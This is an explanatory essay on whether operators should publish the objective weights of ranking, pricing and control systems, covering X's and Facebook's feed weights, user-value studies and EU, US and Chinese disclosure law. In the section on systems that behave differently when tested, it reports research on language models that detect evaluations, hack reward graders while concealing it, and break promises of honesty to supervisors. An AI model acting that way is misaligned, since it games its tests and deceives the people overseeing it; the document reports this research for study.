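Change logs and inspections are expensive, so an operator might ask why outsiders need the weights at all when they can test what the system does. One answer concerns alignment, which here means how far a system makes the trade-offs that affected people would accept. The argument has two premises:

- An objective weight sets how much of one objective the system will give up for a gain in another.
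- A behavioural test covers only the situations that the testers try.

If both are true, published weights can reveal trade-offs that no test has met.

### Rare situations

Suppose a heating controller minimises the cost of electricity plus €2 for each degree-hour of discomfort, and it takes 1 kWh to avoid one degree-hour. At the usual price of €0.30 per kWh, heating is always worthwhile and the house stays warm. If the price rose above €2 during a shortage, this controller would stop heating, while one with a weight of €20 would keep heating unless the price passed €20.

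An auditor who watched both houses for a year of ordinary prices would find no difference between them, though a resident could see the difference at once by reading the two weights. The formula also counts the tenth degree of cold the same as the first, so the €2 controller would not restart as the house got colder.

Random testing is a poor way to find such cases. If shortages affect one hour in 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen hours has less than a 10% chance of including one. Testers would need about 30,000 hours for a 95% chance. With a simulator they could set the price to €3 directly, but only if they thought to try it. They can work out which price to try from the weight.

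Weights are a less reliable guide to unusual situations than they seem, because each weight multiplies a forecast, and predictors trained on ordinary days are often least reliable on unusual ones. The controller may also have a frost-protection rule that overrides the formula. A resident can learn from the weight what the formula requires in a shortage, but needs a test to see what the controller does. The list of weights can mislead even in common situations, as the five points for blood type did in the lung score.

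### Objectives with no weight

A system's behaviour rarely shows whether it gives an interest a small weight or none, as in the example of the seller with a price cap. A full statement of the formula would show which.

A system can strongly affect something its formula doesn't mention. The weights X has published are mainly for actions such as likes, replies and reports, and none of the main ones refers to politics. In an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), which Nature Asia summarises, X users assigned to the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. Switching people back to the chronological feed had little effect on their views.

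Nobody could have predicted this effect from the weights, so researchers needed a behavioural test to find it. They would also need more than the weights to explain it. Perhaps people reply to activists more than to newspapers, in which case the reply weight could have political effects that nobody at X intended.

### Evidence of intent

When a test reveals harm, an operator can say it was an accident, but a dated record of the weights makes that harder to claim. Facebook's data scientists linked angry reactions to misinformation in 2019, but the company didn't set the weight of those reactions to zero until September 2020. So for months Facebook knowingly gave extra reach to posts it expected to make people angry, although it may have had other reasons for keeping the weight.

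A weight's value alone is weaker evidence of intent. Twitter's original weights only offset differences in how often people took each action, Shopee's software sets its ranking parameters automatically, and apparently nobody chose the discount on indigenous families' gains in Mexico's anti-poverty programme. To judge intent, people need to know who chose a weight, what they knew about its effects and which alternatives they rejected.

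### Systems that behave differently when tested

A system can also pass its tests because it detects them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The US Environmental Protection Agency says in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that about 590,000 cars were involved and that some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

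More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating. Publishing the software's settings would have exposed it only if the company had included those used on the road, and a company willing to cheat would probably have left them out. Measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, which is also a behavioural test, reveals the difference from laboratory results without the manufacturer's help. The case therefore supports surprise tests and inspections at least as much as publication.

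*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of language models that recognise an evaluation and choose the answer they predict the evaluator will reward.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could study its parameters and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only put questions to the model and read its answers, and it failed to find the objective.

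This is good evidence that auditors benefit from seeing more than behaviour, although only one team worked without the extra access. It is less direct evidence for publishing objective weights, because the successful teams had the trained network and its data. They were not given a short list of priorities, and the model did not contain one.

### When engagement stands in for what readers want

A weight applies to whatever the system measures. Feed rankers mostly measure engagement. Two studies of Twitter (now X) compared the resulting feeds with what users said they wanted.

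In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a month before Twitter published its code. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the average differences between the two sets, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the ratings were spread.

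| Outcome | Personalised feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

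Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the personalised feed. The algorithm was therefore succeeding by its own measure while choosing political tweets that people wanted less than those they would have seen in date order. The weights alone would show that Twitter valued replies, but not that readers might reply to tweets they would rather not see.

The researchers then ranked the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated by how much the participant said they wanted to see them, and picked the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the tweets in the personalised feed, mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Using hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets avoided much of this problem. A platform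 has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so its results might differ.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also reported their feelings immediately after each tweet, so their answers provide little evidence about lasting effects. The 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues found no significant change in people's hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months.

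A second study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The sample matched national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, according to a passage quoted by 404 Media. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) explains that participants completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers scored posts for the same values and compared the accounts people followed with what the algorithm chose for them.

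People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with those values. In an article republished by Stuff, members of the team attribute this to replies. People tended to like posts they agreed with but often replied to posts they objected to, and the algorithm appeared to learn most from the replies. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

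Only 6.8% of the interactions in the study were replies, but Twitter's 2023 weights help explain how they could matter so much. In 1,000 interactions, 68 replies at 13.5 points each would total 918 points. The other 932 interactions would total 466 points if they were all likes at 0.5 points each, or 932 points if they were all reposts at 1 point each. Replies would therefore have counted for about one to two times as much as everything else combined. This is a rough estimate, since X may have changed the weights by late 2024 and ranks posts by predicted actions instead of past ones. The study was also observational, so it can't prove that the reply weight caused the mismatch.

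Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the explanation. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. He said that X gave the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He was probably referring to the bonus for accounts that follow each other, which makes the reply weight only four times as large. Readers can correct his figure from the published numbers, but they would have to study people's feeds to check whether ragebait fell.

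### When a low weight reflects a noisy forecast

An operator may give a low weight to an action it values a good deal. *Choosing the Right Weights*, by Milli, Pierson and Garg, shows that this can happen even on a platform that cares only about its readers.

In their model, a platform has to rank two posts, and the reader would value one more than the other on reflection. The platform forecasts several actions for each post and adds up the forecasts with weights. An action is "value-faithful" if the reader is much more likely to take it on the better post. The forecasts also contain random error, measured by their variance. The weights most likely to put the better post first are proportional to

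value-faithfulness / variance

Consider a feed that uses only likes and saves.

| | Like | Save |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of the action on the better post (percentage points) | 2 | 4 |
| Variance of the forecast | 1 | 8 |
| Value-faithfulness divided by variance | 2 | 0.5 |

A save is twice as good a sign of value as a like, but the best weight for a save is only a quarter of the weight for a like. With these weights, the better post comes first about 96% of the time. If the platform ignored the errors and gave saves twice the weight of likes, that figure would fall to 89%. An outsider who saw the better set of weights might well conclude that the platform didn't care about saves.

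If the platform then collects more data and the variance for saves falls from 8 to 1, the best weight for a save becomes twice that for a like, even though readers value saved posts exactly as before. X cut its reply weight from 13.5 to 5 between 2023 and 2026. It may have decided that replies were a poor sign of value, or it may have been adjusting for noisier forecasts or more frequent replies. Publishing the variance of each forecast would help distinguish these explanations.

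Milli, Pierson and Garg also model how writers respond to the weights. Each writer can spend effort on attracting a particular action, for instance by writing a clickbait headline to get clicks. In the model, two competing writers end up making the same effort, so the order of their posts doesn't change and the best weights for the reader stay the same. But the writers have wasted their effort, and they would be better off if the platform gave more weight to actions that are hard to manipulate. The reader and the writers can therefore want different weights, so an operator that calls its weights "aligned" should say whether it means aligned with readers, writers or both.

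The result for readers assumes that the effort doesn't affect the quality of the posts. The researchers note that it wouldn't hold if effort improved them. It presumably also wouldn't hold if effort made them worse, as European parties described when they told Facebook that its ranking had pushed them towards negative messages.

The researchers tested the basic formula, without the writers' responses, on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They used links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month, and considered six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. Each month they estimated the best weights, then used them to rank the next month's links. They compared three lists:

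| List | How the weights were set |
|---|---|
| Facebook's | 1 for a like, 5 for every other reaction |
| Value only | In proportion to value-faithfulness |
| Value and noise | Value-faithfulness divided by variance |

The list that accounted for noise did best on the researchers' measure of value to users. Its top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites than the top links from either of the other lists. The value-only list gave the most weight to loves and likes, while the list that accounted for noise gave the most to loves and wows. Both lists used the same estimates of value, so likes dropped out of the top two because of noise.

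The measure of user value assumes that a love reaction is worth one unit and that other reactions are worth more or less depending on how closely they track love reactions. A platform could use user surveys instead. The findings on misinformation and site quality are more persuasive because they came from fact-checkers and expert ratings, which the formula didn't use. The test also gave every user the same ranking, so a personalised feed might gain more or less.

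### When a trained system pursues something else

In a feed with a run-time formula, the published weights directly determine the scores, but a system trained by reinforcement learning may have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with its reward. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known example in which software playing a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Anyone who read the reward would have expected the software to look for the coin, and its behaviour seemed to confirm this as long as the coin was on the right.

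Their own experiment concerns a harder case. Developers often train language models with a grader, which automatically scores the model's answers. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task.

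They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. They did this with early and late versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

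The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. Both copies had the same past rewards, so publishing them would not have revealed which copy would break its promise. These versions had no safety training, and the results don't show how often the released o3 would do this.

Here a carefully designed behavioural test revealed something that a list of reward weights would not have shown. The same caution applies to simpler systems, such as the controllers in the building competition. Nobody suspects them of gaming a grader, but those trained with the official weights still ended up far from the trade-off that the weights specified.

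### Weights that affected people would choose

Even if an operator publishes weights that describe exactly what its system does, they don't show whether the system is aligned with anyone. Readers know that X multiplies the chance of a report by −234, but they don't know what weight users would prefer, so they can't say whether 234 is too high or too low.

The lung score comes closest to having such a standard, because people who object to the higher weight on distance can point to the low priority that efficiency received in OPTN's public exercise. None of the feeds or pricing engines described earlier has a similar comparison.

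Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) developed a way to collect such weights in *WeBuildAI*. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would mean longer drives for volunteers.

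The researchers asked people to choose between pairs of possible recipients. Suppose one pantry is 12 miles away in an area with 40% poverty, and another is 4 miles away in an area with 20% poverty. A participant who picks the farther pantry accepts eight extra miles for 20 percentage points of poverty, so avoiding a mile is worth at most 2.5 points to them. If they pick the nearer one, it is worth at least 2.5. Further questions narrow the range. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the software calculates the weights that best fit all their answers.

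Participants could also score the factors directly. They then compared example decisions from the two models and chose the model that better reflected their views. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), the final models covered eight factors, including travel time, local income and the number of weeks since the last donation.

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks every possible recipient, and the software combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. In this invented example, each participant scores a recipient by its poverty rate minus a number of points for every mile.

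| Recipient | Volunteer (6 points per mile) | Pantry worker (1 point per mile) | Donor (2.5 points per mile) | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near: 2 miles, 10% poverty | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 2 |
| Middle: 5 miles, 25% poverty | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 4 |
| Far: 12 miles, 40% poverty | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 3 |

The middle recipient wins and the far one comes second. If the charity averaged the three weights instead, each mile would lower a recipient's score by about 3.2 points. The middle recipient would still win, but the near one would come second. Because the ranking depends on how the charity combines the three people's views, an operator can't claim to use "the public's weights" without explaining how it combined them.

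In tests on past donations, the combined models distributed food more equitably than the charity's staff had, without hurting efficiency. The models also seem to have captured individual views fairly well. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that the models predicted people's choices between pairs with roughly 90% accuracy, after many participants had answered up to 100 questions.

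That is a lot of questions for eight factors, and other exercises have asked for even more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a kidney allocation dataset with about 400 comparisons from each person for just five patient characteristics. Few people would answer enough questions to set all of X's roughly sixty weights, and those who did would also need to know how common each action is and how well X predicts it. It would be more practical to ask people about a few outcomes they care about, such as how many angry posts they would tolerate to see more news, and let engineers find weights that achieve those outcomes.

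Another option is to let each person choose the weights. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let social media users weight basic human values, and software that reorders their feeds to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users created feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from their usual feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants found feeds based on their stated preferences more satisfying.

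Personal weights avoid the problem of combining everyone's views, but they reflect only what the reader wants. Someone who enjoys attacks on a minority could ask for more of them, and the targets would have no say. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could become echo chambers, although he suspects that many people want to see a variety of views.

Lee and colleagues' exercise also left out some of the people with most at stake. It began with 23 volunteers from the charity's staff, donors, recipient organisations and drivers, of whom 15 completed every session. All but one were white. The recipient organisations' clients, who eat the food, took no part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought the clients knew too little about the delivery process to judge its effects on others, so staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them.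 Lee and colleagues said they would look for a way to include clients in future and would recruit more people from minority groups.

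## What the law requires operators to disclose

X chose to publish its ranking weights. None of the laws described here would have required it to, although some come close. Several EU laws require operators to explain the "relative importance" of the factors behind a ranking or decision, and one requires developers to record what their system optimises. The table starts with the law whose wording is closest to requiring disclosure of weights.

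| Law | What the operator must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | "what the system is designed to optimise for" | Authorities, on request |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 9 | Main parameters and their "relative importance" | Workers and their representatives; authorities on request |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6a | Main ranking parameters and their "relative importance" | Shoppers |
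| EU platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Main ranking parameters and "the reasons for" their relative importance | Sellers |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main parameters and "the reasons for" their relative importance | Users |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | The person the decision concerns |
| Minnesota social media law | How ranking uses judgements of content quality | The public |
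| Chinese algorithm rules, Article 16 | Basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | Users |
| New York pricing law | That an algorithm used the customer's personal data | Shoppers |

### The AI Act's technical documentation

Under the AI Act, the developer of a "high-risk" system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The documentation must cover what the system optimises and "the relevance of the different parameters". If the Act applied to Zalando's pricing engine, a proper description of what it optimises would be its formula, profit plus α times revenue. The requirement about parameters is less clear, because a parameter could be an objective or just an input to the predictor.

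The developer must keep the documentation for ten years and give it to the authorities if they ask. The public has no right to see it. Most of the systems described in earlier sections fall outside the high-risk list. The list includes software that scores people's creditworthiness, prices life and health insurance, or assigns work according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, but not software that sets ordinary shop prices, runs social media feeds or controls an office thermostat.

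These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the systems just listed.

### Workers and people refused a contract

The Platform Work Directive requires more disclosure to the people affected. Companies such as Uber must tell workers which main parameters their automated systems take into account and their relative importance. This covers decisions about pay, including the price of a single job. Workers get a concise written explanation by their first working day and a detailed one if they ask. Their representatives get the detailed version without asking. The company must also explain changes that affect working conditions before it makes them, so workers should have some of the benefits of a change log.

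Representatives can bring in an expert to help them read this information. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A driver in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Some countries already had similar rules. Since 2021, Spanish employers have had to tell works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions of algorithms that affect working conditions. In 2022, Italy introduced a duty to disclose the main parameters of such systems, and a year later limited it to fully automated ones. The directive doesn't cover the British drivers who shared their records with Binns and colleagues, because the UK has left the EU.

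The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities interpreted this to include the factors considered and their "weight", though only "on an aggregate level".

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same words in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that simply sending her a complex formula would not be enough. An operator that published only a list of weights could therefore fail this duty.

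The court suggested that the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell a customer that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. This avoids the problem of units and lets her check whether the reason makes sense. But it shows only how the formula affected her, not the exchange rate it applies to everyone. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much to pass on.

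### Marketplaces and feeds

The Consumer Rights Directive, one of two EU laws that cover the order of search results in online marketplaces, requires a marketplace to tell shoppers the main parameters that determine the ranking and their relative importance. A separate duty requires sellers to say when they have personalised a price by automated means, but not to explain how.

The platform-to-business regulation protects the shops and hotels that sell through marketplaces and booking sites. It requires these platforms to explain the main parameters that determine their rankings and why some matter more than others. It explicitly exempts them from disclosing their algorithms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation because it thought newer laws had largely replaced it.

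The Digital Services Act (DSA), one of those newer laws, covers social media feeds. Article 27, which Prighter's *Recommender system transparency* reproduces in full, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems "in plain and intelligible language" in their terms and conditions. Platforms must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily.

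Taken literally, the law would let an operator explain why a parameter is important without stating how important it is. For example, the explanation "Replies matter because they show that people are interested" would be equally true with a reply weight of 5 or 50.

### Three answers to "most important"

Suppose a court ordered a platform to name the most significant criterion in its feed. The weights below come from X, but the probabilities are invented.

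| Predicted action | Weight | Average probability | Difference between highest and lowest probability | Average contribution | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.023 |

Reports have the largest weight, likes contribute most to the average score, and replies have the most effect on which post comes first. The platform could defensibly name any of the three as the most important. A question about inputs instead of predicted actions would have a fourth answer, perhaps the reader's history with the author. None of the EU laws above defines relative importance precisely enough to choose between these answers.

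The ambiguity would matter more to a courier than to most social media users. A delivery app might offer each job to the courier with the highest score, where each star of customer rating adds 10 points and each minute's distance from the restaurant subtracts 1. If couriers in the city centre differ by up to 0.4 stars and two minutes, ratings count for up to 4 points and distance for up to 2. If distances in the suburbs differ by up to 18 minutes, distance counts for up to 18 points there. "Rating is more important than distance" would then be true for some couriers and false for others. It would help them more to know that a tenth of a star makes up for one minute, along with the usual ranges in their area, which is the same information that swing weighting requires.

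### How platforms define "main parameters"

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and the auditor rates its compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first reports came out in late 2024.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how six platforms and their auditors handled Article 27 in that first round. The table's last column describes how the auditors checked the significant criteria and their relative importance.

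| Platform and auditor | Platform's definition of "main parameters" | Auditor's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (EY) | None listed | Eight steps, including internal reviews of its documentation and one sample change to a recommender |
| YouTube (EY) | None listed | Four steps, including a reading of its public explanations to see if they were reasonable |
| Pinterest (EY) | Criteria that are "most significant in determining" what users see | Six steps, including a comparison of the parameters with its terms |
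| Snapchat (EY) | "Primary factors determining output" | Five steps, including a check that its terms and policies describe the main criteria |
| TikTok (KPMG) | "broad categories of signals" | Three steps, including a reading of its documentation |
| X (FTI Consulting) | None listed | A comparison of public and internal documents |

TikTok's definition is the least demanding. It lists broad categories (information about the user, the content and the user's interactions) that would describe almost any personalised feed. Pinterest's definition at least requires someone to work out which criteria matter most. None of the six platforms appears to have given its auditor a definition of relative importance.

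Facebook did define other vague terms in numbers. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Facebook told its auditor that 72 hours counts as "timely" for deciding complaints. It also counts seven infringements in a year as "frequently" posting illegal content. A platform that can define these terms could presumably also put a number on the influence of a reply.

The institute wants the definition of main parameters to cover input data, values and weights. This would settle whether the disclosure must include weights, but regulators would still have to specify which kind of weight.

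### What the auditors tested

Holznagel found that EY's reports generally copied the text of the law as the standard for judging Facebook, adding Facebook's own definitions where they existed. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on how to interpret the law. An auditor that doesn't interpret "relative importance" can check only whether a page says something about it.

At YouTube, EY went further and inspected the recommender's documentation and code. It concluded that the main parameters matched those Google had published, but declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". A reader can conclude that Google's list names real parameters, but not that it reflects how much each one influences recommendations.

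Auditors can be exacting about the wording of these lists. In the second round of audits, EY told Google to name "recency" as a main parameter of the Google Maps community feed, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). Google, which had described the feed as based on users' "preferences and past activities", agreed to review the text and mention recency. Users will then know that newer posts have an advantage, but not how much newer a post must be to outrank a more relevant one.

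Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found that the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tested the same legal duty in different ways. Their study covered users' ability to change their recommendations, but not the list of parameters. At YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and was easy to find, and its two reports were nearly identical. KPMG looked for evidence that TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period, but said it couldn't get enough because the recommender kept changing.

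TikTok's auditor admitted this limit and gave the platform a negative verdict on that point. The other platforms passed, although Solarova and colleagues think their systems were about as hard to verify. If they are right, a platform with a candid auditor can look worse than one with a less demanding auditor.

Solarova and colleagues also cite research on TikTok's explanations for individual recommendations. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed this. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users, run over weeks. These tests could catch false explanations, but recovering the weights from them would be as hard as from any other study of behaviour.

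The overall audit opinions are little help to readers, because a single failed duty makes the whole opinion negative. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in the second round 19 platforms received a negative opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. Google's five services all received negative opinions while passing 94% of the individual checks.

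### Two audits of X

X's two audits reached different conclusions about the part of Article 27 on the significant criteria and the reasons for their importance. FTI Consulting's report, published by X (2024), gave a negative verdict, finding that X's page didn't clearly explain either. FTI had asked X for any analysis of the parameters' relative importance, but X hadn't provided one.

FTI recommended that X name three criteria for "light ranking", an early stage that narrows down the posts: how much people in general had engaged with a post, how much the reader had engaged with its author, and how credible the author was. For "heavy ranking", the more detailed stage, FTI wrote that there were "no weights assigned to each parameter" and that X should make this clear. X blacked out the next ten bullet points, which set out what it should tell users instead.

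This statement is surprising because Twitter had published weights for the heavy ranker's predictions about five months before the audit period began. FTI probably meant the inputs to the neural network, not the predictions that Twitter's weights multiply. If so, FTI was correct, but users who followed its advice would have wrongly believed that the ranking had no weights.

According to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), the company updated its help page to explain the signals and "the (lack of) relative importance of one parameter over another". X also said that it consistently tells users that how they interact with content is the most important factor. Both statements can be true only if "parameter" and "factor" mean different things. X planned to add a sentence to its terms for EU users that names their engagement, their chosen topics and the tastes of similar people, but does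 not show that a reply counts for more than a like.

X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. In BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), X passes every part of Article 27 without comments. BDO asked X about its documentation, reviewed it, and concluded that it contained the significant criteria and the reasons for their importance. The audit steps listed in the report don't include measuring how much any criterion affects the ranking. X had updated its help page by late September 2024, about a month into the new audit period, so some of the improvement may be real. But if the page still described the criteria as lacking relative importance, it is hard to see which reasons BDO found there.

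BDO also gave no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the duty to assess risks from the design of recommender systems. FTI had given X a negative verdict on that duty. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, points out that BDO was following guidance from an accounting industry group, on the grounds that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Only two of the 19 platforms in the first round changed auditors for the second. Albert asks whether an audit system can work if a company can replace a critical auditor with a more deferential one.

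Under the DSA, the Commission can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems, which could include the weights, without relying on auditors. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information to platforms under the DSA, 15 of which led to investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching other transparency duties, not for how it described its ranking.

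### Notices and free speech in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 27, but some states have passed their own laws. New York's, in force since November 2025, applies when a seller uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. The seller must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", in capitals. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1,000.

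Like the statement in the FTC's proposal, the notice may prompt shoppers to compare prices elsewhere but leaves out the seller's objective. The notice requirement might not have applied to Instacart's price tests if the company assigned prices at random without using personal data, as it said it did.

Minnesota's law, in force since July 2025, is more ambitious. It requires social media platforms to explain publicly how they assess what users consider high-quality content, and how they weigh those assessments against other signals in the ranking. Platforms must also describe product experiments on 1,000 or more users and the effects on what people saw. A full answer would come close to showing what a company tested before choosing its weights, which X's 2026 release left out. The law doesn't specify a format, so a platform could try to comply with a few general sentences.

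Companies can challenge such laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are generally more tolerant of laws that require companies to state plain facts about a product. A retailers' association argued that New York's notice was misleading and would alarm customers, but a federal judge dismissed its case in October 2025 because the notice was factual.

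Requirements to disclose content moderation practices have fared worse in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against part of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The same year, the Supreme Court held in Moody v. NetChoice that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

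A list of weights doesn't fit neatly into either category. "A report has a weight of −234" is a fact about software, like an ingredient on a label. But a platform could argue that the number reflects an editorial judgement about what belongs in its feed, and that having to explain the number would force it to defend that judgement. On this view, a law could more easily require platforms to disclose the weights than the explanations that make them useful.

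### China's algorithm rules and Douyin

China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Operators must tell users that they use these algorithms and publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms in a suitable form. Services that could influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit a self-assessment. As in the EU, officials can therefore learn more than users. The rules also forbid sellers from using algorithms to charge people unreasonably different prices based on their preferences or buying habits.

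In November 2024 the regulator and other agencies began a campaign against abuses of algorithms, in which they called for more transparency. The following spring Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, opened a website explaining its recommendations. Douyin says it ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of actions such as liking, commenting on or finishing a video.

Douyin's formula is the same kind as the one in the TikTok document that The New York Times described in 2021, and Douyin also left out the values of the weights. Chinese users now have an official description of the scoring method, which is more than Europeans get from TikTok's "broad categories of signals".

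## The arguments for and against publication

None of these laws requires operators to publish their weights, so most can decide for themselves. The case for publishing has three premises:

- Choosing objective weights means deciding whose interests give way when aims conflict.
- The choice imposes costs on people who had no part in it.
- Those people can contest a trade-off only if they can see it.

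A weight that trades a tenant's comfort against a landlord's energy bill is clearly a value choice, but some weights only correct for rare actions or noisy forecasts. Readers can't tell the two kinds apart unless the operator publishes both the number and the reason for it, so the existence of purely corrective weights is a poor argument for secrecy.

Being made worse off by a decision doesn't by itself entitle someone to an explanation. Few people think a café that raises its prices should show customers its accounts. The argument for publishing the weights is stronger when people can't easily go elsewhere, like tenants or patients waiting for lung transplants, or when one operator sets a trade-off for millions of people.

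The third premise is too strong. Instacart stopped its price tests after volunteers who hadn't seen any weights compared screenshots. People can protest against a harm they can measure, but they need the weights to dispute how the operator balanced that harm against its other aims. For example, a tenant who doesn't know the weights can complain that a flat is cold, but can't object that the heating software will spend only 20 cents to prevent an hour at one degree too cold.

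*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives the example of an employer whose software favours tall candidates for a job restocking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't change their height, but can point out that short people are better at stocking the lower shelves. An applicant who also knew how much weight the software gives height could ask whether ten centimetres should count for as much as a year's experience.

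### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms publish four things about their feeds:

- the data that goes into the ranking
- every value in the formula and its weight, for the system as a whole and not for each user
- the measures they use for long-term user value, meaning how well the feed serves what people want on reflection
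- the measures they use to judge the teams that design the ranking.

The institute says the weights reveal which values have more or less impact on the ranking. This is true only of effective weights, so platforms would have to publish ranges as well. A single list of weights also wouldn't work for Pinterest, where software picks different weights for each request.

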